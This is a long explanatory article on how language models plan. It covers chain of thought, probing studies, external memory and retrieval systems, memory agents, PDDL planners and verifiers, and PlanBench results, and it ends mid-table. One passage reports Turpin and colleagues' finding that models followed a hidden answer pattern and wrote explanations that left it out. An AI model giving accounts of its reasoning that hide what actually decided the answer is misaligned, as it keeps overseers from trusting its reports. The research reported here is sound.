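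Tree of Thoughts (Yao et al., 2023) lets a model keep several alternatives open. The model proposes a few possible next steps and judges how promising each one is. A program keeps the best steps, and the process repeats from those. The best-known test was the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers with basic arithmetic to get 24. For 4, 9, 10 and 13, one solution is 10 − 4 = 6, then 13 − 9 = 4, then 6 × 4 = 24. GPT-4 solved 4% of the games with an ordinary chain of thought and 74% with Tree of Thoughts. The surrounding program does some of the planning, because it determines which steps to keep and when to go back.

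In *ReAct* (2022), also led by Yao, the model writes a short thought and then an action, such as a search. A program carries out the action and adds the result to the text before the model writes its next thought. If the model looks up the bank's opening hours and learns that it closes at noon, it can change the plan before setting out. With only one or two examples in the prompt, ReAct's success rates in ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks, and WebShop, a simulated online shop, were 34 and 10 percentage points above those of agents trained by imitation or reinforcement learning.

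Those numbers are now out of date. Reasoning models have learned much of the technique in training, and write long chains of thought without being shown how. They can also be much smaller than the models Wei and colleagues needed. In He and colleagues' tests, a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model's score on a maths benchmark fell by more than 50 percentage points when it had to answer without its chain of thought. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) note in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* that GPT-5 and Claude Code adjust the amount of reasoning to the request.

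### Is there a plan before the model writes one?

If a model worked out its plan before writing any reasoning, the written reasoning would only report that plan. Several earlier studies seemed to support the idea that models plan this early, because probes could predict a model's answer, or features of its reasoning, from its activations at the start. Xu and colleagues tested the idea more broadly, on 12 kinds of task.

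They collected chains of thought from Qwen3-32B and from a 7-billion-parameter model that they had trained on these tasks by reinforcement learning to make its reasoning shorter and more decisive. For each layer, they trained probes on the activation at one token to predict the next eight tokens, the total length of the reasoning, and the final answer. If a model has a detailed plan, all three should be predictable early on.

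One of the tasks, Parity, asks whether some digit, say 2, appears an even or an odd number of times in a long string. The models solve it by counting through the string. Probes that read the specially trained model predicted the answer with these probabilities, where guessing would give 0.5:

| Point in the chain of thought | Probability of the right answer |
|---|---|
| Three digits before the last | 0.49 |
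| Two digits before the last | 0.51 |
| One digit before the last | 0.51 |
| Just after the last digit | 0.97 |

The same thing happened in a task about paths through a graph. The answer became readable only once the model had written out a complete path or loop, about one step before the end of its reasoning.

The wording, too, was predictable only a short way ahead. For the specially trained model, the probe's top five guesses included the right token more than half the time for the next two tokens, and accuracy generally fell for later ones. Predictions of the total length were mostly unreliable.

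Parity was an exception on both measures. Probes could predict its wording further ahead, and they predicted its length well. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the task, since counting through a string produces repetitive text. A longer string also takes longer to count, so the probe could estimate the length from the input alone. In Subsum, a task that involves adding numbers from a list, the working also grows with the list, and length was again predictable. The prediction failed in the graph task, where length depends on the path between two points, which isn't obvious from the input.

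On easy questions about general knowledge and common sense, however, probes could often predict the answer from the first few tokens of the reasoning. These predictions were usually worse than the answers the model gave when asked to reply directly, so they look more like first impressions than a finished plan. Xu and colleagues used them to decide when reasoning was unnecessary. Qwen3-32B could skip its chain of thought on 16.2% of the common-sense questions and 12.4% of those in a general knowledge test, while average accuracy across all the tasks fell by 0.03 percentage points. The method never skipped the reasoning on Parity.

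The study is good evidence against the idea that models silently finish the reasoning and then write it up, but weaker evidence that they have no plan. A person about to count the 2s in a string knows what to do but doesn't know the answer, so a probe for the answer would miss that plan. The probes for wording and length come closer to detecting a plan, but one such as "check each digit, then report" doesn't determine the exact words or the number of tokens. A probe can also miss information in a form it can't read. Models could have a rough plan of procedure before they start writing, though these results give little reason to expect a detailed one.

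### Two planning abilities

Written reasoning may also help with only part of planning. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared open models from the Qwen, Gemma and Granite families under three conditions. The models answered directly, wrote a chain of thought first, or kept files listing the states still to explore, the states already visited, dead ends and possible answers. The files let the models backtrack, as in Tree of Thoughts.

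The test had 1,040 questions of eight kinds, set in small formal worlds where a program could check every answer. Huang and colleagues then asked whether a single planning ability could account for the pattern of right and wrong answers. They borrowed a method from educational testing, which estimates the ability of each test-taker and the difficulty of each question. The version that best balanced fit and simplicity had two abilities:

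$$p_{ij} = \sigma(\theta_{i1} - b_{j1}) \times \sigma(\theta_{i2} - b_{j2})$$

Here $p_{ij}$ is the chance that model *i* answers question *j* correctly, $\theta$ is ability, $b$ is difficulty, and $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. Because the formula multiplies the two parts, strength in one ability can't make up for weakness in the other. A model with a 0.9 chance on one part and a 0.1 chance on the other has a 0.09 chance of answering correctly.

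Huang and colleagues call one ability *operational reasoning*, which means working out what a planner can do now and what would follow. In the errands example, this includes whether the woman can pay the cleaner yet and what she will have after visiting the bank. They call the other *structural enumeration*, which means surveying the possibilities as a whole. This includes whether any route leads to the goal, and whether every successful route passes through a particular state, such as having cash in hand.

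In the Qwen3.5 models, size and written reasoning affected the two abilities very differently:

| Change | Operational reasoning | Structural enumeration |
|---|---|---|
| Larger model (per unit of log size) | +4.34 | +0.07 |
| Chain of thought instead of a direct answer | +1.81 | −0.39 |
| Working files instead of a direct answer | +1.97 | −1.19 |

Seven of the eight models that could use the files properly did no better overall with them than with a chain of thought. So a model that has somewhere to write down a search can't necessarily carry one out.

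In a follow-up experiment, Qwen3.5-27B was much better at using a list of reachable states than at producing one. On questions about which states can be reached, it scored 56.9% with a chain of thought and 70.0% when the researchers supplied a complete and correct list. When it had to write a program to produce the list, it scored only 35.4%, mostly because it described the problem wrongly in the program. Across the whole test, the final answer was right every time the program's list was right.

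The evidence for two abilities is stronger than the evidence for this explanation, because a complete list helped much less on other tasks. It raised the score on questions about which actions could ever become possible only from 6.9% to 10.0%, and it didn't help with finding the states that every route must pass through. Huang and colleagues tested models with up to 27 billion parameters but not the leading commercial systems, which may do better at structural enumeration. Pan and colleagues also report an earlier study of Blocksworld, a puzzle about stacking blocks, in which a chain of thought helped only when the worked examples closely resembled the test problems.

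### Do the written steps drive the answer?

A chain of thought can look like the reason for an answer when it isn't. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin and colleagues (2023) gave models multiple-choice examples in which the correct option was always A. The models then chose A more often on new questions and wrote explanations that didn't mention the pattern. If an explanation can leave out what decided the answer, the model might have given the same answer without writing the explanation.

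The direct way to test whether written reasoning does the planning is to change the text. He and colleagues let reasoning models finish their chains of thought on maths problems, altered the chains, and made the models answer immediately. They used three DeepSeek-R1 models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters and Qwen3-32B.

| Change to the chain of thought | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|
| Replace it with filler | Falls by 52 to 82 percentage points |
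| Shuffle the sentences | Changes by at most 4.5 points |
| Shuffle the tokens | Falls to the level of an empty chain |

The large drop caused by filler means that most of these answers depended on what the models had written. On the 2024 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, Qwen3-32B answered 13% correctly when only the first quarter of its chain was kept, 33% with half and 60% with three quarters. The share of problems whose answer already appeared in the retained part rose similarly, from 16% to 38% to 68%.

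That last result suggests that, once the reasoning is over, the model mostly finds the stated answer and repeats it. This would also explain why shuffling the sentences does so little harm, since the shuffle happens after the reasoning is written. Shuffling therefore can't show whether the order mattered while the model was writing. To test that, an experimenter has to change a step partway through and let the model continue, which is closer to the test Boman proposed with slightly corrupted steps.

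Theory and experiment agree most closely on problems with many dependent steps. If a model correctly solves a problem that a single pass can't, some of the computation must depend on the written text. The text need not describe that computation faithfully or even be readable, because He and colleagues' proofs apply to any sequence of tokens that later passes can use. The objection is stronger for easy questions, where a single pass may already produce the answer. With filler in place of their reasoning, the four models still solved between 13% and 33% of the problems in MATH-500, a standard maths benchmark, and the largest model solved the most.

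## The view that plans belong in an external memory

A model loses access to its chain of thought when the session ends or the context window fills up. On this view, the plan for a long task should therefore be stored outside the model, in a file or database, and a program should copy it into the context when the model needs it. Engineers call the program around a model its harness, or scaffold. The harness builds the context, runs the model's tools and determines what information carries over from one call to the next.

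Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *Externalization in LLM Agents*, argue that many of the largest gains in reliability have come from changing a model's surroundings rather than the model itself. A plan in a file survives a crash or a closed session, and another model can pick it up. A person can also open the file, see that the cleaner comes before the bank, and swap the two lines. Zhou and colleagues cite the cognitive scientist Donald Norman's point that a shopping list turns a recall problem into a recognition problem without enlarging the shopper's memory. Similarly, a model can read "bank: done, cleaner: next" instead of working out its progress from a long transcript.

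A bigger context window doesn't remove the need for external memory. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) point out in *The Horizon Gap* that the number of steps in a task, the number of tokens a model can read at once, and whether information survives between sessions can all vary independently. A harness can take a model with a short window through a long task by summarising as it goes. Even with a huge window, a model may start every session without any information from earlier ones.

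### From a question to a passage

Retrieval augmentation means fetching items from an external store and placing them in the context before the model writes. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, built an early version around Wikipedia. It works in six steps:

1. Split the text into passages. Wikipedia gave 21 million passages of 100 words.
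2. Embed each passage, which means turning it into a vector. The network that does this has learned to give a passage and the questions it answers similar vectors.
3. Index the vectors, so that a program can find close matches without comparing all 21 million.
4. Query the index. A second network turns the user's question into a vector, and the index returns the few passages that match it best.
5. Insert the passages into the model's input, next to the question.
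6. Generate the answer.

Lewis and colleagues inserted one passage at a time and combined the results. For a question *x*, an answer *y* made of tokens $y_1$ to $y_N$, and a passage *z*, the probability of the answer is a sum over the *k* passages retrieved:

$$p(y \mid x) \approx \sum_{z \in \text{top-}k} p_\eta(z \mid x) \prod_{i=1}^{N} p_\theta(y_i \mid x, z, y_{1:i-1}), \qquad p_\eta(z \mid x) \propto \exp\left(d(z)^\top q(x)\right)$$

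Here $d(z)$ and $q(x)$ are the vectors of the passage and the question, so $p_\eta$ measures how well they match. $p_\theta$ is the language model's probability for each token. Suppose someone asks whether a dry cleaner takes cards. The cleaner's notice gets a weight of 0.7 and a general article on dry cleaning gets 0.3. If the model answers "no" with probability 0.9 after reading the notice and 0.2 after reading the article, the total probability of "no" is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69. Most later systems skip the sum and put all the retrieved passages into the context together.

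A second version sums over the passages separately for each token, so each token can draw on a different passage. When this version wrote a quiz clue that named two of Hemingway's novels, the passage about each novel had the most weight as the model began that novel's title. The weights evened out after the title's first token, apparently because the model could complete the title from its own parameters.

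The language model in this system had 400 million parameters. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, the system gave the exact answer 44.5% of the time, compared with 36.6% for an 11-billion-parameter model without a store. The researchers could also update the facts available to the system by replacing the index, without retraining.

### What a planner can fetch

A store can help a planner in four ways, which leave different amounts of work to the model.

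| What the store holds | In the errands example | What the model still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Facts about conditions and effects | The cleaner takes only cash | Find an order of steps that fits the facts |
| Past cases | Last month she went to the cleaner first and couldn't pay | Judge whether the case applies, and draw the lesson |
| Reusable skills | A routine that looks up opening hours and sorts the stops | Choose the routine and supply the details |
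| The current plan | Bank (done), cleaner (next), library | Carry out the next step, and notice if the plan no longer fits |

Only the last row is a plan in the way Anna's card is. The Wikipedia results concern facts, so they don't show that a model can follow a plan it has stored. Three systems from 2023 cover the other rows.

### Diaries, lessons and skills

*Generative Agents* (2023) describes a simulated village of 25 characters, each run by the model behind ChatGPT at the time. When the researchers gave the model only a character's background and the time of day, a student named Klaus would eat lunch at 12:00, again at 12:30 and again at 1:00, because lunch was a plausible choice each time. So they had the model plan the day in advance, first in five to eight broad pieces, then by the hour, then in steps of 5 to 15 minutes.

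The program stored these plans in a "memory stream", a log that also held everything the character had observed. At each moment it showed the model the latest observations and asked whether to continue or react. If the character reacted, the model rewrote the plan from that point on. The plan was therefore persistent but open to revision. The program recorded every observation automatically, the model wrote the plans, and a formula selected what the model would read:

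$$\text{score} = \text{recency} + \text{importance} + \text{relevance}$$

Recency is 0.995 raised to the number of hours since the program last retrieved the memory. Importance is a rating from 1 to 10 that the model gives when the memory is new. Relevance is the similarity between the memory's vector and the vector of the current situation. The program rescales each of the three so that the lowest value among the memories becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1.

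Suppose the woman with the errands is such a character. She is standing outside the cleaner's, and her stream holds three memories. The figures in brackets are the values before rescaling.

| Memory | Recency | Importance | Relevance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today's plan: bank, cleaner, library | 1.00 (1 hour) | 0.00 (3) | 0.80 (0.60) | 1.80 |
| A quarrel with her sister | 0.63 (48 hours) | 1.00 (8) | 0.00 (0.20) | 1.63 |
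| The cleaner takes only cash | 0.00 (168 hours) | 0.20 (4) | 1.00 (0.70) | 1.20 |

If the context has room for two memories, the model reads the plan and the quarrel but not the reason for the plan's order. If the program had retrieved the cash rule an hour earlier for some other purpose, the rule would have scored 2.20 and ranked first. According to *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026), most retrieval-based memories still use this scheme.

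In *Reflexion*, Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023) had a model write notes after each failed attempt at a task, recording what went wrong and what to try next. The harness pasted these notes into the prompt for the next attempt, keeping only the last three so that they would fit. In the household game ALFWorld, a simple rule made the agent stop and reflect if it had repeated an action with the same result more than three times or had taken more than 30 actions. With reflection, the system completed 130 of 134 tasks within 12 rounds of attempts, whereas without it, progress stopped after the sixth or seventh round.

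That score counts repeated attempts at the same tasks, so it isn't comparable with success on a first try. A separate test on questions about Wikipedia is more informative about memory. Written reflections raised accuracy by 8 percentage points more than showing the model a record of its last attempt, which suggests that the lesson helped more than the record. *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (2026) applies the method to household devices, again with a limit of three notes.

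*Voyager* (2023) describes a system that plays the building game Minecraft and stores its skills as programs. The model writes a short program for each task, such as making a tool, and the harness keeps the program in a library if it works. *VoyagerVision* (2025) explains that a second copy of the model checks the result before the harness saves the program. Later programs can call earlier ones, and the library remained useful when the researchers started a new world. These skills resemble the routines that training can put in the weights, except that a person can read and delete them.

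### How current agents keep a plan

Coding agents may work on one task for hours, and they often combine several methods. The simplest is a plan file or task list, in which the model writes down the steps and marks each as pending or done. Many agents also have a file of standing instructions for a project, such as the CLAUDE.md files that Anthropic's coding agent loads when a session begins.

A checkpoint is a saved copy of the state of the work, such as the project's files and the steps completed. The harness can restart from it after a crash or a bad change. Paging takes its name from operating systems, which move data between fast memory and disk. In MemGPT, which Packer and colleagues introduced in 2023, the model calls functions to move text from the context into a store, and to search the store and bring text back.

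In compaction, the model summarizes the work so far when the context window is nearly full, and the harness starts a new window with that summary in place of the transcript.

| Method | Who decides what to write | Who decides when to read it |
|---|---|---|
| Plan file or task list | The model, usually on instructions from the harness | The model, by opening the file, or the harness, by adding it to each call |
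| Checkpoint | The harness, at set points | The harness or the user, when something has gone wrong |
| Paging | The model, after a warning that the window is filling up | The model, by calling a search function |
| Compaction | The harness sets the moment; the model chooses what to include | Nobody, since the summary is already in the context |

According to *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of its September 2026 model, each compaction can leave out details such as why a fix failed. In Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, Astra can instead keep notes that carry over between context windows, and it can search earlier windows for anything missing from the notes. The feature was experimental at launch, and OpenAI gave no figures for how much it helps.

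### When to bring a memory back

A stored fact is useful only if it reaches the context before the decision that depends on it. If the model has to request the fact, it must first detect that something may be missing. In several studies from 2026, a separate model or program detects this instead.

*Remember When It Matters* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues at Meta, 2026) describes agents that find a requirement early on and violate it later, or retry a command that has already failed. The information may still be in the context window without affecting the next action. To address this, the paper pairs the model doing the task, the worker, with a second model called the memory agent. At every step, the memory agent reads the task, the last eight messages and a bank of notes. It first edits the bank, adding facts and records of failed attempts or deleting old entries. Then it either adds a short reminder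 to the worker's next call or adds nothing. The worker controls neither what the memory agent writes nor when a reminder arrives.

In one customer-service test, a passenger claimed Gold status, but the airline's records listed him as a regular member. Without the memory agent, the worker paid compensation based on his claim. When the memory agent was used, it reminded the worker in time to rely on verified records.

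With Claude Opus 4.6 as the memory agent, Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed 39 of 85 command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, up from 32. When Opus 4.6 also did the work, the number rose only from 37 to 39. On τ²-Bench, a set of 278 customer-service conversations about flights, shopping and telephone service, the researchers also removed parts of the design, with Sonnet 4.5 as the worker:

| Setup | Passed, all conversations | Average of the three domains |
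|---|---|---|
| No memory agent | 55.0% | 57.5% |
| Full design | 61.2% | 64.3% |
| A reminder at every step, never silence | 61.5% | 63.5% |
| The whole bank shown at every step | 58.6% | 61.5% |
| Reminders, but no bank | 60.8% | 61.0% |
| Mem0, a general memory product | 60.8% | 62.1% |

Selecting what to show the worker did better than showing it everything, but the evidence for staying silent and for the bank is weak. Across all conversations, a memory agent that kept no notes produced almost all of the gain. Part of the benefit may come from Opus 4.6, the stronger of the two models, reading the latest messages and giving good advice. The bank helped more with balance between domains, because reminders without it made the airline results worse. These differences are also small for single runs, and elsewhere in the paper the full design scores 61.8% on the same conversations.

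A weaker memory agent can make the worker perform worse. In a separate set of command-line tasks, a model with 27 billion parameters that had not been trained for the role lowered the worker's average score from 0.709 to 0.693. After training, the same model raised the score to 0.734.

*Who Schedules Agent Memory?* (Zhuang, Liu and Ren, 2026) separates the timing of recall from the quality of the memory store. Its system, MemSidecar, has two modes. In the first, called Hooks, a model attaches a small test to each memory it writes. For example, the test for the memory "run unit tests before deploying this project" checks whether the next action is a deployment. The harness runs the test before each action. If the action matches, the harness inserts the memory and lets the agent reconsider. In the second mode, Foresight, another model reads the task at the start, predicts up to four questions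 the agent will need to look up in memory, and fetches the answers in the background.

The researchers gave four methods the same store and changed only the way the agent obtained memories from it. The agent, GPT-5.4-mini, worked through 173 tasks in simulated personal apps:

| Method | Checkpoints passed | Time per task |
|---|---|---|
| Mem0's access method | 35.7% | 149 seconds |
| DeepSeek's harness | 39.2% | 137 seconds |
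| Hooks | 41.2% | 83 seconds |
| Foresight | 44.3% | 110 seconds |

DeepSeek's harness had scored 36.5% with its own store, nearly 8 points below Foresight. So about 5 of those points came from timing and the rest from the store. But neither mode came close to solving long tasks. In a harder test where later stages depend on earlier ones, Foresight completed 4.8% of the group travel plans, the best result of any method.

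Khan and Lipizzi (2026), in *Memory in the Loop*, ask how often an agent can afford to look. Suppose that memory may take up a share β of the running time, that a reasoning step takes *r* seconds, and that a lookup takes *c* seconds. The number of lookups the agent can afford per step is then

$$f_{\max} = \frac{\beta}{1-\beta} \cdot \frac{r}{c}$$

If lookups can take 10% of each one-second step, an agent can make about 950 per step when the store is inside its own program and the embedding happens locally. If the program has to send the text over a network for embedding, the number falls to 0.55, or less than one per step.

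To test whether this affects behaviour, the researchers had a model sort 24 security alerts, half of which were reworded duplicates. The model could see only its last four exchanges. Before each investigation, the harness checked the store for an earlier investigation of the same incident, and it could spend at most 100 milliseconds per turn on these checks. With the local store, the agent never repeated an investigation. When the researchers added a delay of 110 milliseconds to each lookup, no check fitted the limit, and the agent repeated the investigation for an average of 7.2 of the 12 duplicates. The slower store returned equally correct answers, so the repeats were entirely due to missed checks. The size of the effect depends on the limit, which the researchers chose. Because the harness did all the writing and reading, a lookup was certain to happen whenever there was time for one.

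### Stale plans, missed entries and lossy summaries

A stored plan doesn't update itself when circumstances change. If the bank closes early, a file that lists "bank, cleaner, library" is still just as relevant to the errands, so a search will still return it. The retrieval score in *Generative Agents* can even favour an outdated plan, because it measures recency from the last retrieval, not from when the plan was written. If an agent consults an old plan every hour, the plan's recency score stays high. Some part of the system has to compare the plan with new observations, as the village program did at every step. Zhuang and colleagues have a model update the store at the end of each stage, replacing old entries with new observations, but a plan can go out of date in the middle of a stage.

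Retrieval can also miss an entry that is in the store. In another of Khan and Lipizzi's tests, a user planning a trip stated five requirements early and asked for them all at the end, by which time they had left the model's window. Four GPT-5 models recalled none of them without a memory and averaged between 3.6 and 4.8 with one. The store had kept everything the models wrote, but they had saved the same requirement several times in different words because they could no longer see their earlier saves. They then searched only once, requesting eight items, and duplicates took the place of other requirements in the results. When the harness rejected near-duplicates, the averages rose to between 4.8 and 5.0.

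Models without a store that repeated all five requirements at the end of each reply always recalled them all. This method costs more as the conversation grows, and by 25 turns the store was cheaper for all four models. But for a plan of a few lines, copying it into each reply may be safer than relying on a search.

A summary can drop the one detail that a later step needs. Suppose that compaction turns a long discussion of the errands into "bank, then cleaner, then library" and leaves out the rule about cash. The model can follow this plan as long as nothing goes wrong. But if there is a long queue at the bank, going to the cleaner first will look sensible, because nothing in the context rules it out. The next compaction works from the summary, so it can't restore the rule. Codex's searchable windows would still contain it, but the model would have to think to search for a rule that its summary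 doesn't mention.

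## The view that planning needs an explicit world model or an outside planner

Saving a plan to a file does not correct its mistakes. If a model writes "cleaner, bank, library" into its task list, every later session will start from the wrong order. On this view, something other than the language model has to catch the mistake. This requires an explicit world model and a program that uses the world model's predictions to search for a plan, or at least to check one.

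Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, note that a forward pass takes about as long on a hard question as on an easy one of the same length. For example, no program can decide in every case whether a theorem follows from a set of statements in first-order logic, and some searches for a proof never end. A language model gives a yes or no after one forward pass, whatever the theorem, so its answer can't come from a search that runs until it finds a proof. Kambhampati and colleagues conclude that the model is doing approximate retrieval, which means producing something that resembles the solutions in its training text.

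Proponents of this view accept that models know a great deal about planning, but they argue that people mistake this knowledge for the ability to assemble a plan that works. A wedding plan, for example, can read well even if nobody has checked whether its steps interfere with each other, and proponents expect retrieval to fail when they do.

### Three blocks and a validator

Blocksworld is a puzzle in which a hand moves blocks one at a time and can lift a block only if nothing is on top of it. Suppose block C sits on block A, and block B stands alone on the table. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C.

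Planning researchers describe such puzzles in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language. A domain file defines the possible actions, and a task file gives the objects, the initial state and the goal. The action of lifting a block from the table looks like this:

```
(:action pick-up
  :parameters (?b)
  :precondition (and (clear ?b) (on-table ?b) (arm-empty))
  :effect (and (holding ?b)
               (not (clear ?b)) (not (on-table ?b))
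               (not (arm-empty))))
```

A state *s* is the set of facts that are true at one moment. The action *a* is possible only if *s* contains all its preconditions. The effects marked "not" then become false, the other effects become true, and everything else stays as it was:

$$s' = (s \setminus \mathrm{del}(a)) \cup \mathrm{add}(a), \qquad \text{provided } \mathrm{pre}(a) \subseteq s$$

With four such actions (pick up, put down, stack and unstack), the domain file is a complete world model of the puzzle. VAL, a standard validation program, can run any proposed plan through it. Here is a plausible plan for the three blocks:

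| Step | Action | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unstack C from A | The hand holds C; A and B are clear |
| 2 | Put down C | All three blocks are on the table |
| 3 | Pick up A | The hand holds A; B and C are clear |
| 4 | Stack A on B | A is on B; A and C are clear |
| 5 | Pick up B | Rejected, because B is not clear |
| 6 | Stack B on C | |

Step 4 makes the plan look sensible because it achieves half of the goal, but it also puts A on top of B, which has to move next. The order matters here, as it did with the bank and the cleaner. The plan works if the hand stacks B on C before it stacks A on B.

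Checking a plan takes one pass through its steps, but finding one can take a long search. Three blocks have only 22 states, including those with a block in the hand, while ten blocks have about 59 million, even counting only those with the hand empty. A classical planner starts from the initial state, applies every action the rules allow, and continues from the states it estimates are closest to the goal. Planners commonly estimate this distance as if no action ever made a fact false.

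### Propose, check, send back

In LLM-Modulo, the design that Kambhampati and colleagues recommend, the language model proposes a complete plan and outside programs called critics check it. If the plan fails, a controller combines the criticisms into a new prompt and the model tries again. A critic may return just "try again", a single error, or a list of all the errors. For the plan above, a critic could report that step 5 fails because A is on B.

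Hard critics such as VAL check whether the plan works. Soft critics check things like style, and a language model can serve as one. The model also converts its plans into the format each critic needs and helps people write the domain file. People contribute once per domain and once per problem, but they stay out of the loop of generating and checking plans, because someone who keeps prompting until the plan is right may be supplying the solution through hints.

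This loop is *sound*, meaning that any plan it returns is valid according to the hard critics. It may not be *complete*, because it finds no plan if the model never proposes a valid one. Soundness also depends on the rules being correct. If the domain file for the errands left out the cleaner's cash rule, a validator would accept "cleaner, bank, library".

With VAL as the critic, accuracy rose to 82% on Blocksworld problems within 15 rounds, and to 70% in Logistics, a domain about moving packages by truck and plane. On a version of Blocksworld with disguised names, accuracy reached only about 10%, because the model rarely proposed anything close to a valid plan.

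Kambhampati and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 could act as its own critic on a graph-colouring puzzle. It did worse when it criticised its own solutions than when they took its first answer, because it passed over correct colourings and went on to wrong ones. Later work suggests that a model may have more information about an answer than its stated judgement reveals. Huang and colleagues trained a probe on the activations of open models to judge whether proposed answers to planning questions were valid. The probe was right 66% of the time on average, compared with 50% for the models' stated judgements.

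### Three ways to divide the work

LLM-Modulo leaves the search to the model's guesses. Other designs give it to a program.

LLM+P, which Liu and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses the model as a translator. People supply the domain file. The model reads a problem in ordinary language and writes the task file, which for the three blocks would contain these lines:

```
(:init (on C A) (on-table A) (on-table B)
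       (clear B) (clear C) (arm-empty))
(:goal (and (on A B) (on B C)))
```

A classical planner then finds the plan, and the model can translate it back into ordinary language. The plan is guaranteed to be correct only for the problem described in the task file, so a mistranslation can still ruin the result. If the model wrongly wrote that C is on the table, the planner would return a correct plan for a different problem. Kambhampati and colleagues object that translation is too small a role for a language model, and that the design can handle only problems PDDL can express and the planner can solve in time. They also concede that a classical planner can be orders of magnitude more efficient on problems that suit it.

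RAP, short for Reasoning via Planning (Hao et al., 2023), needs no domain file. As Rodionov (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, describes it, the language model proposes the actions and also acts as the world model, inside a method called Monte Carlo tree search. The program builds a tree whose branches are actions and whose nodes are predicted states. Each round has four stages:

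1. Select a path through the tree, starting at the initial state and choosing one action at each node.
2. Expand the node at the end of the path. The model proposes a few actions and predicts the state that each would produce.
3. Simulate further steps from one of those states, until the plan reaches the goal or a length limit, and add up the rewards. In Blocksworld, the reward can combine the model's own probability for an action with the number of goal conditions met.
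4. Pass the result back up the path, updating the estimated value of every action on it.

In the first stage, the program chooses the action that maximises

$$a^* = \arg\max_{a \in A(s)} \left[ Q(s,a) + w \sqrt{\frac{\ln N(s)}{N(c(s,a))}} \right]$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the estimated value of action *a* in state *s*, $N(s)$ is the number of visits to *s* so far, and $c(s,a)$ is the state that *a* leads to. The second term is larger for actions the program has tried less often, and *w* sets the weight of that term.

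Suppose that all three blocks are on the table and the program has visited this state ten times. It picked up A seven times, with an estimated value of 0.5, and B three times, with an estimated value of 0.4. With *w* = 1, the scores are 0.5 + 0.57 = 1.07 for A and 0.4 + 0.88 = 1.28 for B. The program therefore tries B next and may find that building from the bottom works. But if the model wrongly predicts that B stays clear with A on top of it, the search will return the faulty plan as readily as a correct one.

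A third approach has the language model write the world model as a program. In WorldCoder (Tang et al., 2024), the language model uses records of the agent's actions and their results to write a Python simulator, which takes a state and an action and returns the next state. If the simulator's predictions don't match the records, the language model repairs the code. A planner then searches in the simulator instead of the real environment. Code World Models (Dainese et al., 2024) use Monte Carlo tree search in the coding stage too, to choose among new drafts and repairs of the program.

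Suppose the first simulator for Blocksworld lets the hand pick up any block on the table, even one with another block on top. The agent plans the faulty tower, tries to pick up B, and nothing moves. This result contradicts the simulator, so the model adds the condition that a block must be uncovered before the hand can lift it. But if the agent had never tried to lift a covered block, the simulator would have passed every check despite the error. WorldCoder reduces this risk by favouring simulators in which some plan reaches the goal, which gives the agent a reason to test them. Rodionov uses a set of unfamiliar games to test whether a strong coding agent still benefits from keeping such a simulator.

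| Design | Source of the world model | What searches | An error that can get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-Modulo | Rules written in advance for the critics | Nothing; the model guesses until a plan passes | A rule missing from the critics |
| LLM+P | A domain file written by people | A classical planner | A wrong translation of the problem |
| RAP | The language model's predictions | Monte Carlo tree search | A wrong prediction of the next state |
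| WorldCoder | Code written by the model and repaired from experience | A planner that runs the code | A rule that no recorded action has tested |

### PlanBench

The same group at Arizona State built *PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022), the test that most strongly supported its case. *PlanBench* generates problems from PDDL files, translates them into English with templates, and checks the answers by program. It has about 26,250 prompts. Its main set contains 600 Blocksworld problems, with three to five blocks and solutions of 2 to 16 steps. It tests planning and related skills, such as predicting what a sequence of actions will do.

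| Task in Blocksworld | GPT-4, correct |
|---|---|
| Produce a valid plan | 34.3% |
| Produce the cheapest plan | 33.0% |
| Judge a plan and explain any fault | 58.6% |
| Predict the state after a sequence of actions | 31.8% |
| Make a new plan after an unexpected change | 48.1% |
| Extend a repeated pattern to a new problem | 28.2% |
| Reuse part of a plan from the prompt | 65.3% |
| Recognise a goal stated differently | 58.0–87.0% |

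The prediction score is directly relevant to RAP, which relies on the model to predict every next state. GPT-4 correctly predicted the outcome of fewer than a third of whole sequences, although a search only requires it to predict one step at a time, which is easier.

PlanBench also includes disguised versions of its problems, in which misleading words or random strings replace the names of actions, objects and relations. The renaming makes no difference to a classical planner. GPT-4's score fell from 34.3% to 4.3%. Llama 3.1 405B, the best ordinary model on the plain version at 62.6%, solved 5 of the 600 disguised problems. Even with a glossary that translated the disguised names back into the familiar ones, GPT-4 reached only 10%. These results fit the retrieval account well, because changing the names should have lowered the models' scores much less if they had been working from the stated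 rules.

### The jump with o1

OpenAI released o1-preview, its first large reasoning model (LRM), in September 2024. Within a week, Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati had tested it on PlanBench in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024). The model solved 97.8% of the plain Blocksworld problems, 52.8% of those with misleading names and 37.3% of those with random strings as names.

The researchers then tested o1-preview on harder problems. It solved 23.6% of 110 plain problems that had 6 to 20 blocks and needed at least 20 steps. They also altered 100 of the small problems so that no plan could reach the goal. o1-preview identified 27 of these as impossible and produced a full, necessarily wrong plan for 54. Identifying an impossible problem requires ruling out every route, so it draws on what Huang and colleagues call structural enumeration. In their tests, this ability hardly improved with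 model size or written reasoning.

Running o1-preview on 100 problems cost about $42, compared with $1.80 for GPT-4. o1-preview took 40 seconds per plain problem, while Fast Downward, a classical planner, solved all 600 problems in a fraction of a second each on a personal computer.

In a longer study, Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in Strawberry Fields*, put o1-preview into an LLM-Modulo loop with at most ten rounds:

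| Test set | Alone | With a verifier | Cost in dollars, alone | Cost in dollars, with a verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
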